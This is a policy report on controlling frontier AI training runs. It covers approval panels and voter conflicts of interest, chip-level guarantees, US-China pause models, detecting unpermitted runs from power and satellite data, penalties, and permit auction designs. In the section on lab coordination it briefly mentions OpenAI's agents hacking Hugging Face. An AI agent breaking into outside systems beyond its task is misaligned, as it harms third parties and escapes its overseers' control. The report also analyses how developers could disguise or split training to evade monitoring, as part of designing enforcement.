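A wrong refusal usually causes some delay, but a wrong approval could cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues regard a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable and would delay superintelligence until the critical alignment problems are solved. In this report's terms, they think β is too high for any available panel.

Suppose a harmful run would do 10,000 times as much harm as a worthwhile run does good, and one run in ten is harmful. β is then about 1,100, and no run should start even if all five approvers vote yes. Nine approvers who are as accurate and independent as those five could still allow some runs. If at least eight of the nine had to approve, 44% of worthwhile runs would pass, as would about one in 50,000 harmful runs.

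Shared mistakes remove that possibility. If the evidence misleads everyone with probability *s*, whichever kind of run it is, then even a unanimous vote by an unlimited number of approvers can multiply the odds that a run is worthwhile by no more than

(1 − *s*) / *s*

That is 9 when *s* is 10% and 99 when *s* is 1%. With β at 1,100, no run is justified unless the chance of a shared mistake is below about 0.09%. Nobody can show that today's safety tests are that reliable. For the most dangerous runs, a government would gain more from developing independent tests than from adding votes or raising the approval threshold.

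For runs with a lower β, a strict rule blocks fewer worthwhile ones if developers can apply again. If five approvers must all agree and each application gets a fresh, independent review, a worthwhile run has an 86% chance of passing within five attempts, compared with 33% on the first. A harmful run's chance rises only to 0.16%. Both figures are better than those for a single vote requiring four approvals out of five. But if the same people review the same evidence, later votes will mostly repeat the first one or reflect the developer's persistence. Developers should therefore have to change a refused run or supply new evidence before applying again.

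## Who holds the votes and what they stand to gain

The calculations for different approval thresholds assumed that every approver wants what is best for the public. Real approvers also have their own interests. An approver that considers only those interests applies the same test as an impartial regulator, but uses its own gain and loss instead of the total benefit and damage. The table shows the result for the earlier example, a run that would bring $5 billion of benefits and could cause $500 billion of damage. The stakes are invented, and all the voters agree on how risky the run is.

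| Voter | Own gain if the run goes ahead | Own loss in a disaster | Votes yes if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected, taken together | $5 billion | $500 billion | 1% |
| Rival developer | −$2 billion, from lost customers | $50 billion | Never votes yes |
| Evaluator hoping for another contract | $10 million | $100 million | 10% |
| Insurer of the run | $2 billion | $50 billion | 4% |
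| Developer's own government | $4 billion | $100 billion | 4% |
| Foreign government | $0.5 billion | $200 billion | 0.25% |

If the risk is 2%, the run should not go ahead, but the evaluator, the insurer and the developer's government would vote for it and form a majority. If the risk is 0.5%, the run should go ahead, but the rival and the foreign government would block it if all five voters must agree.

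Experts tend to favour mixed panels. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 who should set the limits beyond which advanced AI needs extra precautions. The experts rated each answer from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Who should set the limits | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
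| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies now, governments later | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

They agreed even more strongly, at 1.54, that conflicts of interest can influence the process. They wanted advice from AI companies (1.12) more than from the general public (0.66). The survey covered general limits, not votes on individual runs, and it included no question about the division of seats on a panel, which decides the outcome in the example above.

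### Rival developers

Other developers know the most about a proposed run because they train similar models, know which tests are easy to pass and can recognise an implausible forecast. But they also gain the most from a refusal. In a permit market, a lab must buy a permit to keep it from a rival, whereas a vote lets it block the rival without paying. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei has said that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies down. Even if a lab votes just as conscientiously, a competitor whose run it has blocked can't easily tell that it did.

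Labs can also trade votes. Suppose five labs each propose a run that would earn the lab $10 billion and carries a 2% chance of disaster. A disaster would cost each of the five labs $50 billion and people outside the labs $450 billion in total. The expected cost of each run is then $1 billion to each lab and $9 billion to everyone outside them, or $14 billion in all, so none is worth doing. If a run needs three votes and the labs make no deals, the other four labs vote against each run and nothing passes.

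But if three labs agree to approve one another's runs, each of them gains $7 billion. The two labs outside the deal lose $3 billion each, and everyone else loses $27 billion. A higher approval threshold doesn't protect the public when every voter profits from the same deal. Requiring all five votes makes matters worse, because the labs can then approve all five runs and gain $5 billion each, while everyone else loses $45 billion.

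Competitors have abused regulatory power before. Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board were practising dentists, and from 2006 the board ordered non-dentists who charged less to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that the board was not immune from competition law, because practising dentists controlled it and state officials did not supervise it.

Labs that agreed privately to vote on one another's runs would be in an even weaker legal position. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that American courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between companies, but usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output, whatever the reasons. A joint pause in AI development could count as such an agreement. Even if a court did consider the labs' reasons, it might not accept safety as a justification.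 The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an association of engineers, who argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A lab that lost could owe three times the damage, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials did not.

The legal risk depends on how the labs coordinate. A lab that pauses by itself faces little risk. OpenAI did so after its agents hacked Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A formal agreement carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a common auditor, who tests the models and triggers the pauses, are easier to defend, though one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work. Felstead points out that the commitments, checks and penalties that make a pause effective are also evidence of an illegal agreement.

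To vote on a rival's run, a lab would also need access to the rival's unreleased models and safety research, and Lawfare notes that sharing these may add to the legal uncertainty. According to Just Security, the law is already so unclear that company lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts at other labs about security problems.

A law that required developers to stop at defined levels of capability would largely solve the problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. But Congress could not safely leave the decision to the labs, because in 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set working hours for the rest. It would be better to require rival labs to give evidence about a proposed run and let others vote on it.

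### Evaluators and insurers

Independent evaluators can compare models from several developers and gain nothing from holding one of them back, but at present they have little power. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) found in October that no frontier lab had named anyone outside the company who could stop it. Outsiders can ask questions, issue warnings or publish their findings, but the company makes the final decision.

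Anthropic compares its plan for evaluators inside the company to bank supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervisors have three things these evaluators lack: pay that the bank can't withdraw, agreed steps for escalating a dispute, and the power to act at the end of those steps. They propose paying evaluators from a fund that all the labs pay into. Contracts would let a supervisor stop certain actions, such as starting a run above a compute threshold. These powers would take effect only once a set number of labs had signed, so the first to sign would not fall behind.

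Pooled funding removes an evaluator's reason to please one developer. But an evaluator paid for each round of tests gains by refusing a run and asking for more tests, so a fixed fee for each application would be better. Evaluators may also hope for a job at a lab, which a mandatory waiting period between the two jobs would discourage. Even a well-paid and independent supervisor may hesitate to use its strongest powers. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but did not use them before the bank collapsed in 2023.

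*Who Can Say No?* draws on 50 older institutions, from referees to stock exchange circuit breakers. These examples show that outsiders can hold a veto in many fields, but the paper acknowledges that they don't show the same arrangements would work for AI. Three of its four authors also work on tools for this kind of outside review, so they have an interest in seeing it adopted.

Insurers put their own money at risk, but they have no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the chance of one. If insurance is compulsory, they can stop a run without a formal vote by refusing to cover it. But governments can override that refusal. In the 1950s American insurers would cover a nuclear plant for no more than $60 million, and companies would not build without more protection. In 1957 Congress added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's liability at the total. A government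 eager to stay ahead in AI might do the same, leaving taxpayers and victims to bear the risk that insurers had refused.

### The public, and what compensation changes

Representatives of the public speak for the people who would suffer most of the damage, but they know the least about the technology and depend on others to explain it, which lobbyists on either side could exploit. They may also block runs that would benefit society as a whole if the people they represent expect to lose.

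Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models such a veto. A typical household can buy shares in listed AI companies but not in private ones, so it can't fully protect itself against losing its income to AI. It starts with 70% of all consumption, and the owners of private AI companies have the rest. Each year there is a 1% chance of a leap in AI that raises total consumption by half. There is a 70% chance that the leap goes well for the household and its share rises to 100%. Otherwise its share halves, and its consumption falls by a quarter despite the larger total. The household can prevent the leap by giving up 1% of its consumption every year.

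A leap would raise the household's consumption by about 72% on average, but the household still chooses the veto because Chen assumes that it strongly dislikes risk. Its risk aversion is 10 on the standard economic scale, which means it would give up 19% of its consumption to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 25%. If it could buy shares in every AI company, it would receive 70% of the larger total however the leap turned out, and would not veto.

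The result is fragile. Chen explains in the preface that AI agents wrote most of the paper, and that its general proposition about vetoes is wrong unless extinction risk is excluded. With extinction excluded, the numerical example still works, but only if the household's risk aversion is about 9 or more. At 4, the value Chen uses to calculate share prices, the household would let development continue.

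Compensation can remove this kind of objection. Suppose the government taxes AI owners after a bad leap and gives the money to the household. The household's consumption, as a multiple of what it was before the leap, is

(1 + *η*) × [*φ* + *τ* × (1 − *δτ*) × (1 − *φα*) / *α*]

Here *η* is the rise in total consumption, *α* is the household's original share, *φ* is the fraction of that share it keeps, *τ* is the tax rate and *δτ* is the fraction of the revenue that is wasted. In the example, a 20% tax restores the household's old standard of living even if a tenth of the revenue is wasted. Compensation is easier when total consumption rises more. If total consumption rose tenfold but the household kept only a twentieth of its share, its consumption would halve without a transfer. With a 30% tax, its consumption would rise to 3.5 times the old level, even if 27% of the revenue were wasted.

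Voters will take compensation into account only if they expect the government to pay it. AI owners would have far more money to fight the tax that funds it after a leap in AI capability, so the government should enact the tax before the vote. It should also pay people according to what they lose. A fixed payment for every approved run would be closer to a bribe and would encourage representatives to overlook the danger. Compensation can't address the fear of extinction, because nobody would be left to receive it.

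### Vetoes for governments

Governments have intelligence about foreign projects that no other voter has. They also gain tax revenue and military power from their own developers' runs, and can use their votes to protect a national champion. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines how states might share control of AI through the chips it runs on. Each chip would contain a tamper-resistant processor that enforced agreed rules, such as blocking training above a compute threshold unless the model had passed safety checks. The chip would accept new rules only if enough states had signed them with secret digital keys.

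One option is to name a few major states or groups of states as approvers and give each a veto. The other is to require a supermajority of *k* out of *n* votes, with some states perhaps holding several. A state would then need *n* − *k* + 1 votes to block a rule alone, or six if ten out of 15 were required. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, because the others could otherwise combine against one of them. The others might slow down a type of chip that only one country relies on, or force the leading country to share its technology. States might accept a supermajority if they did not know who was likely to be outvoted, and some would welcome it as a check on a dominant power.

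If every state must approve a new restriction, the state least worried about the danger decides how strict the rules are, whereas if every state must approve a run, the most worried state decides. It therefore matters what happens when states can't agree. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rules expire after about three months, so that everyone has to install the latest version. Any approver could then threaten to refuse to sign, which would let all the chips lock. A majority could be allowed to extend the old rules, but with only three approvers, two could still combine to threaten the third.

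### When the United States and China must both agree

According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the US Treasury argues against a pause on the grounds that China would not pause as well. Requiring both countries to approve every large run would answer this objection if both obeyed the rule. But each would have reasons unrelated to safety for refusing the other's runs. The United States could protect its lead by blocking Chinese runs, and China could stop the gap from widening by blocking American ones. They might then block every run, or trade approvals as the five labs did.

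Whether they would accept such a rule at all depends on how they weigh the danger against the prize. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can each race to superintelligence or pause to make it safe. If a state that races wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both. A state prefers to pause alongside a rival that is also pausing if

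*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/*σ*)) × (rival's chance of winning if both pause) − 1

In a model of two states racing to build superintelligence, *C* is the cost of losing control of AI, measured against a value of 1 for winning safely. *W* is the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the winner takes everything, and *σ* describes the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If *W* is 1, *σ* is 0.1 and the states are level, each will pause if it thinks losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If one state has an 88% chance of winning, it will pause whatever *C* is, but the state that is behind will pause only if *C* is at least 3.6. Sharing the benefits so that *W* falls to 0.7 would lower the threshold for the state that is behind to 2.2.

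The two states must also prefer to stay in the agreement. Aarne and Petrie consider a case in which each values victory at 1.5 times the existing balance of power, and the first to break the agreement has a 75% chance of winning. Breaking the agreement is then worth 1.125 times as much as staying, before counting the risk of catastrophe. They estimate that a perceived 10% chance of catastrophe could be enough to keep both states in.

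Someone in each country also has to cast the vote. *A Narrow Path*, a treaty proposal from ControlAI, relies on national regulators that are independent of politicians. Such independence is unlikely in China, where regulators answer to the Communist Party and often enforce rules in selective campaigns. Local officials may also protect a successful lab. After a national plan to reduce air pollution began in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until the central government sent its own inspectors.

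China's civil nuclear industry is a more promising model. Its regulators also answer to the Party, but they have technical expertise and work alongside inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. A treaty could leave China's vote with its leaders and require evidence that foreign experts can check. The same requirement should apply to the United States, where President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, a nominally independent agency, in 2025.

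Countries without a vote would still face the consequences. The United States and China have about 21% of the world's people. If a disaster would harm everyone equally and the two countries kept all the benefits, they would approve the run in the opening example at any risk below 4.8%, although the limit for the world as a whole is 1%. The Netherlands and Taiwan would have no vote, but they could withhold the machines and chips that large runs need. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver. That would give them a reason to join, but they would first have to agree among themselves.

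### How shared consent has worked

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands have shared control of a dangerous technology since 1970, when they agreed to enrich uranium together through the company Urenco. A committee of the three governments must decide unanimously on matters such as transfers of the technology. The arrangement has lasted more than 50 years, but the partners were already allies. Their vetoes also did not stop A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, from stealing centrifuge designs in the 1970s and taking them to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme.

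A United Nations Security Council resolution needs a supermajority of nine of 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. Although some permanent members are hostile to one another, the Council has passed more than 2,800 resolutions since 1946. It fails most clearly when a permanent member has a direct stake. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a demand that it withdraw from Ukraine, and in June 2025 the United States vetoed a call for a ceasefire in Gaza that the other 14 members supported. Such vetoes often allow a war to continue, whereas a veto over a training run would stop the run. Deadlock over training would therefore be safer, although it could also block useful runs.

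Countries also appear to use aid to buy votes on the UN Security Council. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a developing country rises by 59% while it holds one of the Council's temporary seats. Small states with a vote on training runs could expect similar offers from countries whose developers wanted approval.

To limit self-interest, the UN Charter requires a country to abstain from some votes on disputes to which it is a party, but not from votes on enforcement measures such as sanctions. A treaty on training could go further and bar a government from voting on its own developers' runs. If only the United States and China had votes, each would then decide alone whether the other's runs went ahead. The rule would need at least one more voter, such as the group of smaller states, and a way for that voter to approve a run when the applicant's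 rival refused.

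## Detecting and deterring runs without a permit

A developer that can't get a permit, or doesn't want to pay for one, may train anyway. To catch it, a regulator needs to know where the chips are, what they are running, and whether jobs that look small and separate belong to one large run.

### Finding the chips

New chips are easier to track because they come from so few suppliers. These include TSMC and the only three companies that make the fast memory the chips need (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.

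Chips already sold are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but has located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, but that would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. The table shows how long a site of each size would take to complete a run at 40% utilisation, and what an observer would see.

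| Size of site | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 3 days | 29 days | Very large cooling plant, difficult to hide |
| 10,000 H100s | 29 days | 290 days | Cooling towers, unusual on so small a building |
| 1,000 H100s | 290 days | 8 years | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 H100s | 8 years | 79 years | Almost nothing; the site fits in a 12-metre container |

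In one test, an automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that an owner who actively hides a site could keep 10,000 to 100,000 H100s secret. Satellites are therefore much better suited to enforcing a limit of 10^26 FLOP than the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which 1,000 H100s could reach in a month.

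### Recognising a training run

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times, so a data centre's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for that rhythm in simulated power readings. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Only one of eight disguises worked, hiding training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. A full day of readings still exposed at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At that rate, a regulator watching 1,000 sites would get about one false alarm a day, which seems manageable.

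In small-scale tests, the disguise also raised the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93–267%. For a run that cost as much as Grok 4, that would add roughly $0.5 billion to $1.3 billion. A lab facing a permit price of $7 billion might still pay that to avoid buying a permit, so the extra cost helps deter evasion but can't replace a penalty.

Closer measurements can show what a single chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power draw of an Nvidia H200 and told training from other work with 97% accuracy. As of April, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against operators who try to fool them. Researchers have since begun such tests, including one in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026)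 that uses readings chips already produce. But nobody has shown that these methods work at a full-size data centre whose owner is determined to cheat.

### Joining up split runs

Banks watch for customers who break a large payment into small ones to avoid a reporting rule. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose similar checks for cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power. Each provider would verify its customers' identities and record the compute, speed and internal data traffic of every large job. A regulator would then

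1. flag any job that could be training, starting well below the legal limit (10^24 FLOP if the limit is 10^26);
2. add up a customer's flagged jobs that ran one after another;
3. add up flagged jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data;
4. inspect the customer if the combined compute or speed is too high.

Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit so low that training a frontier model below it would take at least three or four years. A run of 10^26 FLOP spread over three years needs only about 2,600 H100s. Many companies use more than that just to serve customers, so the regulator would have to make many unnecessary inspections. They accept this because they consider a missed run worse.

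Providers already collect most of these records for billing and maintenance, but only some report them to anyone else. The scheme also depends on the provider being independent of the developer. Google trains its largest models on its own chips, so its reports about itself would need an outside check.

### Audits, licences and inspections

Larsen and Dean designed their audited disclosures for this purpose. A company would log every job, with its owner, chips, running time, code and data. It would convert different types of chip to a common unit, sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and estimate how much compute stood idle. Every two weeks or so it would publish the totals, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 projects chosen at random from those it had not classed as capabilities research. An independent auditor would check the result.

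Larsen and Dean don't think this basic version could withstand a company that wanted to cheat. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even then, though they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal. If that means 6% of the company's compute, a company reporting that it spends 15% on research might really be spending 21%. A cap on research would be weaker but still useful. The same error would do more damage to a limit on single runs, because a company with a million H100s could hide 60,000 of them, enough for 10^26 FLOP in about seven weeks.

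Approval of individual runs still needs this kind of accounting, because a developer can evade almost any limit by doing the forbidden work on chips the auditors don't know about (Lifland 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*). Six companies have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, but for a different task, which the White House describes as monitoring model safety (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). California's legislature has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. When the evaluator METR investigated the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI paid for the computing credits (Stan 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). A regulator should pay such costs itself, or the company under investigation could limit the inquiry by limiting the credits.

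Chip-level licences would prevent unpermitted runs instead of detecting them. A licence is a signed code that allows a chip to do a set amount of computation, after which the chip stops until its owner obtains another. A regulator could issue permits in this form. But unless the chip can recognise training, the licences would also ration the compute used to serve customers. Existing prototypes could not withstand an attack by a government. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that it would take two to four years to build into new hardware a related technology, which certifies a chip's work. Older chips would remain outside the system. If the world's stock quadruples every year, today's chips will make up a sixteenth of it in two years, but there will still be about 20 million of them.

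Inspections need the least new technology. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras, visit suspicious sites at short notice and repeat part of a declared job to see whether it gives the same result. If they still have doubts, they can have the chips switched off and check that they stay off. That is reliable, but customers lose their service too. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a LessWrong post by David (in Somerville) (2026), argues that a treaty signed today would probably have to work this way, and that better tools would let the data centres reopen. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one such tool, a device designed to record the data traffic of a group of chips in a form both sides can trust. The American think tank IFP recommends building a fully verifiable data centre, which would show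 whether the methods work together.

### How large the penalty must be

A penalty deters a developer that weighs costs and benefits if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the unpermitted run

In the auction of two permits among four labs, the price was $7 billion. A lab that trains without paying saves that amount. If the chance of detection is 50% and the lab keeps its gain even when caught, the penalty must exceed $14 billion to deter it. Lab C lost the auction and values a run at exactly $7 billion. If the regulator always stops the runs it detects before they finish, C also loses the gain when caught, and a penalty just above $7 billion is enough. For everyone else, early detection matters more than the fine, because a fine can't undo a disaster.

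The government can tell from the auction price how much developers could gain by training without a permit. Winners could each save $7 billion by cheating, and losers would gain at most that much, since they value a run at $7 billion or less. A tighter cap raises the permit price and therefore the gain from cheating, which is a reason to set the penalty as a multiple of the current price. If riskier runs need more permits, the developers of the riskiest runs save the most by cheating.

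A refusal reveals no such figure, and the refused developer stands to gain the full value of the run by training without a permit. The table illustrates this for lab A, which values a run at $9.5 billion.

| Lab A's position | Gain from an unpermitted run | Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can buy a permit for $7 billion | $7 billion | 50% | $14 billion |
| A regulator or panel has refused the run | $9.5 billion | 50% | $19 billion |
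| It trains abroad after a refusal | $9.5 billion | 10% | $95 billion |

If the lab has only $50 billion, it cannot pay the last penalty. A fine would not deter a start-up with $5 billion even if detection were certain, because the start-up could lose only $5 billion and might gain $7 billion. To deter such developers, the government needs other penalties, such as confiscating the model or prosecuting the executives who approved the run.

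### Moving the run abroad

If a national law covers only domestic data centres, a developer can avoid both the permit price and a refusal by training in another country. It then faces no penalty, even if the run is detected. The United States is in the best position to close this gap, because American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Congress could require those companies to report large jobs at their foreign sites. It could also bar models trained without a permit from the American market, which would reduce the gain from training abroad even if US law could not reach the developer.

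Chips that other countries own are harder to control. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. Three included export controls on AI chips, and only one would have restricted cloud access for countries outside the agreement. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns in *The Closing Window* (2026) that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly through both legal sales and smuggling. He would limit direct sales to small buyers and let them rent from large data centres instead. These buyers could still use AI, and the chips would stay where inspectors can find them, but the buyers would depend on a few large providers.

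### How long enforcement could last

Distributed training, which spreads one run over several sites, could weaken enforcement because each site might be too small to attract attention. But the sites normally have to exchange enormous amounts of data. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, researchers cut that traffic about 500-fold, though with only 32 chips and models far smaller than today's largest. Seferis and Fist argue that even a 1,000-fold reduction would leave enough traffic to detect in a frontier run. The largest open models take up about 1 terabyte, so a site that sent out a full copy every 500 steps of a 100,000-step run would send 200 terabytes at regular intervals.

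Their method would fail if the sites could work almost independently. Barnett notes that frontier companies and smaller groups are still publishing more efficient techniques. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or monitoring smaller ones, but the smaller the clusters they regulate, the more owners the rules cover and the more intrusive the checks become.

Better algorithms also make runs harder to detect, even when training isn't distributed. Barnett cites estimates that they reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. A run that now takes 10,000 H100s 290 days would need only 1,000 H100s for the same time after about two years at the lower rate, or about seven months at the higher one. Satellites could not reliably identify a run that small. Barnett gives no date by which governments must act, because nobody knows how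 many untracked chips would be too many or which model will first be dangerous enough to require action. The paper recommends tracking chips now because governments would find it difficult to reverse the spread of hardware and almost impossible to reverse progress in algorithms.

An agreement between countries can also weaken while everyone obeys it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one six months behind the other, that pause AI development for up to three years while their stocks of chips keep doubling every six months. If the lagging country secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, because it progresses mainly by copying and would have less and less to copy. If it resumed after two years, it would need only 5.7 months, because it would have 16 times as many chips.

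The penalty for cheating here is a return to the race. In Gan's example, the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, an undiscovered advance 3.2 and an open race 1.0. A country that cheats gains 0.7 if it goes undiscovered and loses 1.5 if it is caught in time, so a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter it. If *m* is the average number of detections per month that monitoring would produce and *w* is the number of months available, the condition is

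1 − e^(−*m* × *w*) ≥ 0.32

As *w* shrinks, *m* has to rise. With Gan's assumed costs, neither country will pay for an *m* above 0.056 detections a month, so *w* must be at least 6.9 months. After month 18.9, *w* falls below that minimum.

| Assumption changed | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
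| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It cannot start |

Gan chose the values and costs for illustration, so the months are not forecasts. Gan also assumes that a country overtaken during the pause loses decisively. In the simulation, though, a leader that paused for the full three years and then restarted would still reach the most advanced AI first. The shrinking window therefore matters most if a country could use a temporary lead to do lasting harm to its rival.

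The result still raises doubts about *AI 2040*'s Plan A, which includes a five-year pause and lets the stock of chips grow as fast as in Gan's model. To last five years, such an agreement would probably need much cheaper monitoring or a tighter cap on chip production.

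## Combining the mechanisms and comparing the results

The four labs from the auction example can show how much the choice of mechanism matters. The evaluators put the risk of disaster at 12% for lab A's run, 8% for B's, 4% for C's and 6% for D's. Suppose a disaster would do $200 billion of damage, $50 billion of it to the lab itself. (At the earlier figure of $500 billion, none of the runs would be worth doing and the government should refuse all four.) If profit is the only benefit, the runs have these values:

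| Lab | Expected profit | Expected damage | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 billion | $24 billion | −$14 billion |
| B | $11 billion | $16 billion | −$5 billion |
| C | $12 billion | $8 billion | +$4 billion |
| D | $13 billion | $12 billion | +$1 billion |

With two permits, the best result is for C and D to train, a net gain of $5 billion. The worst is for A and B to train, a net loss of $19 billion.

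### Five designs, two permits

| Design | Who trains | Whose estimate of the risk decided it | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regulator refuses any run it rates above 7% | C and D | The regulator's | +$5 billion |
| Plain auction | A and B | Each lab's own | −$19 billion |
| Auction with compulsory insurance | C and D | The evaluators', through the premium | +$5 billion |
| Free permits that labs may trade | A and B | Each lab's own | −$19 billion |
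| Approval by three of five parties | C and D | The middle one of the five | +$5 billion |

The regulator and the insurers use the evaluators' estimates. The five parties each make their own estimate and vote against any run they rate above 7%, so a run gets at least three votes exactly when the middle estimate is 7% or less. The table assumes that the middle estimates match the evaluators'. In the plain auction, A and B bid the most, and under trading they buy the permits from whoever received them.

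The three successful designs would produce different results if C and D withdrew. The regulator and the panel would leave both permits unused. The insured auction would sell them to A and B, who would still bid $4 billion and $7 billion because the insurance covers only the lab's own quarter of the damage. Insurance for the full $200 billion would reduce each lab's bid to the net value of its run, so A and B would not bid.

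A fixed risk limit has the opposite weakness because it doesn't account for a run's value. A's run would break even at a risk of 5%, but the regulator would still approve it at 6.5%, for a net loss of $3 billion.

### When the judges are wrong or have an interest

Suppose the true risks are the same, but badly misleading tests lead the evaluators to estimate A's risk at 4%, B's at 5%, C's at 12% and D's at 8%.

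Alternatively, suppose the labs control the risk assessments. The regulator and the insurers accept each lab's estimate of its own risk, which is 1% for A, 5% for B, 10% for C and 15% for D. On the panel, the labs hold four of the five votes and an accurate evaluator holds the fifth.

| Design | Evaluators badly wrong | Labs do the judging |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator | A and B: −$19 billion | A and B: −$19 billion |
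| Plain auction | A and B: −$19 billion | A and B: −$19 billion |
| Auction with insurance | B and D: −$4 billion | A and B: −$19 billion |
| Free permits with trade | A and B: −$19 billion | A and B: −$19 billion |
| Three of five parties | A and B: −$19 billion | Nobody: 0; C and D: +$5 billion; or A and B: −$19 billion |

The evaluators' mistake does not affect the plain auction or the permit market, because neither uses their findings. The mistake makes the regulator's decision wrong, and the panel's too if all five members rely on the same tests. If three members had sound tests of their own, C and D would still train.

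The insured auction loses less because it takes account of profit as well as risk. D's profit is $3 billion higher than A's and its premium is only $2 billion higher, so D can still outbid A. If the full $200 billion were insured, the difference in premiums would exceed the difference in profits, and A and B would win. Full insurance therefore does the most good when the evaluators are right, but also the most harm when they are wrong.

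A government could also refuse every run, which would give a result of zero. If this were the only mistake the evaluators could make, the regulator would do better than zero only if the evaluators were right at least 79% of the time. The auction with $50 billion of insurance would need them to be right only 44% of the time.

When the labs estimate their own risks, the regulator refuses C and D because they reported their doubts honestly. They would soon learn to report lower figures. The insured auction becomes a plain auction again, because each lab's premium now reflects its own optimism.

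The panel's result depends on the deals the labs make. With no deals, each lab votes for itself and against its rivals. C and D also have the evaluator's support, but that gives them only two votes each, so nobody trains. If C and D agree to back each other, each gets the three votes they need. But if votes are for sale, A and B can outbid C for D's vote, because together they value the permits at $18 billion, compared with $12.5 billion for C and D. The permits then go to the same labs as in the market, although nobody has traded a permit.

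### Why approval should come first

A government can combine the designs by letting a regulator or panel decide which labs qualify and then auctioning permits among them. A lab that is too dangerous can't win a permit by bidding more, because officials have refused it before they see any bids. If more labs qualify than there are permits, the auction determines which of them train, so officials don't have to choose among them. If labs may later resell their permits, the buyer's run needs approval as well.

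Holding the auction before the approval review makes a refusal expensive. A and B would each pay $7 billion before the regulator had to turn them down. If the government kept the money, each lab would lose $7 billion and fight the decision. If it refunded the money, the treasury would lose $14 billion and officials would face complaints about that instead. When approval comes first, a refused lab loses only the review fee.

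The order of the auction and approval also changes how much a lab will spend on lobbying. If all four labs could qualify, A would expect to pay $7 billion for a permit worth $9.5 billion to it, so approval before the auction is worth $2.5 billion. After A has made a nonrefundable payment, approval is worth the full $9.5 billion.

The United States has used the more awkward order for oil leases, selling them before approving the drilling. In 1981 two oil companies paid $156 million for leases off North Carolina, but they still needed further permission to explore and drill. A 1990 law held up that permission, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ordered the government to return the money.

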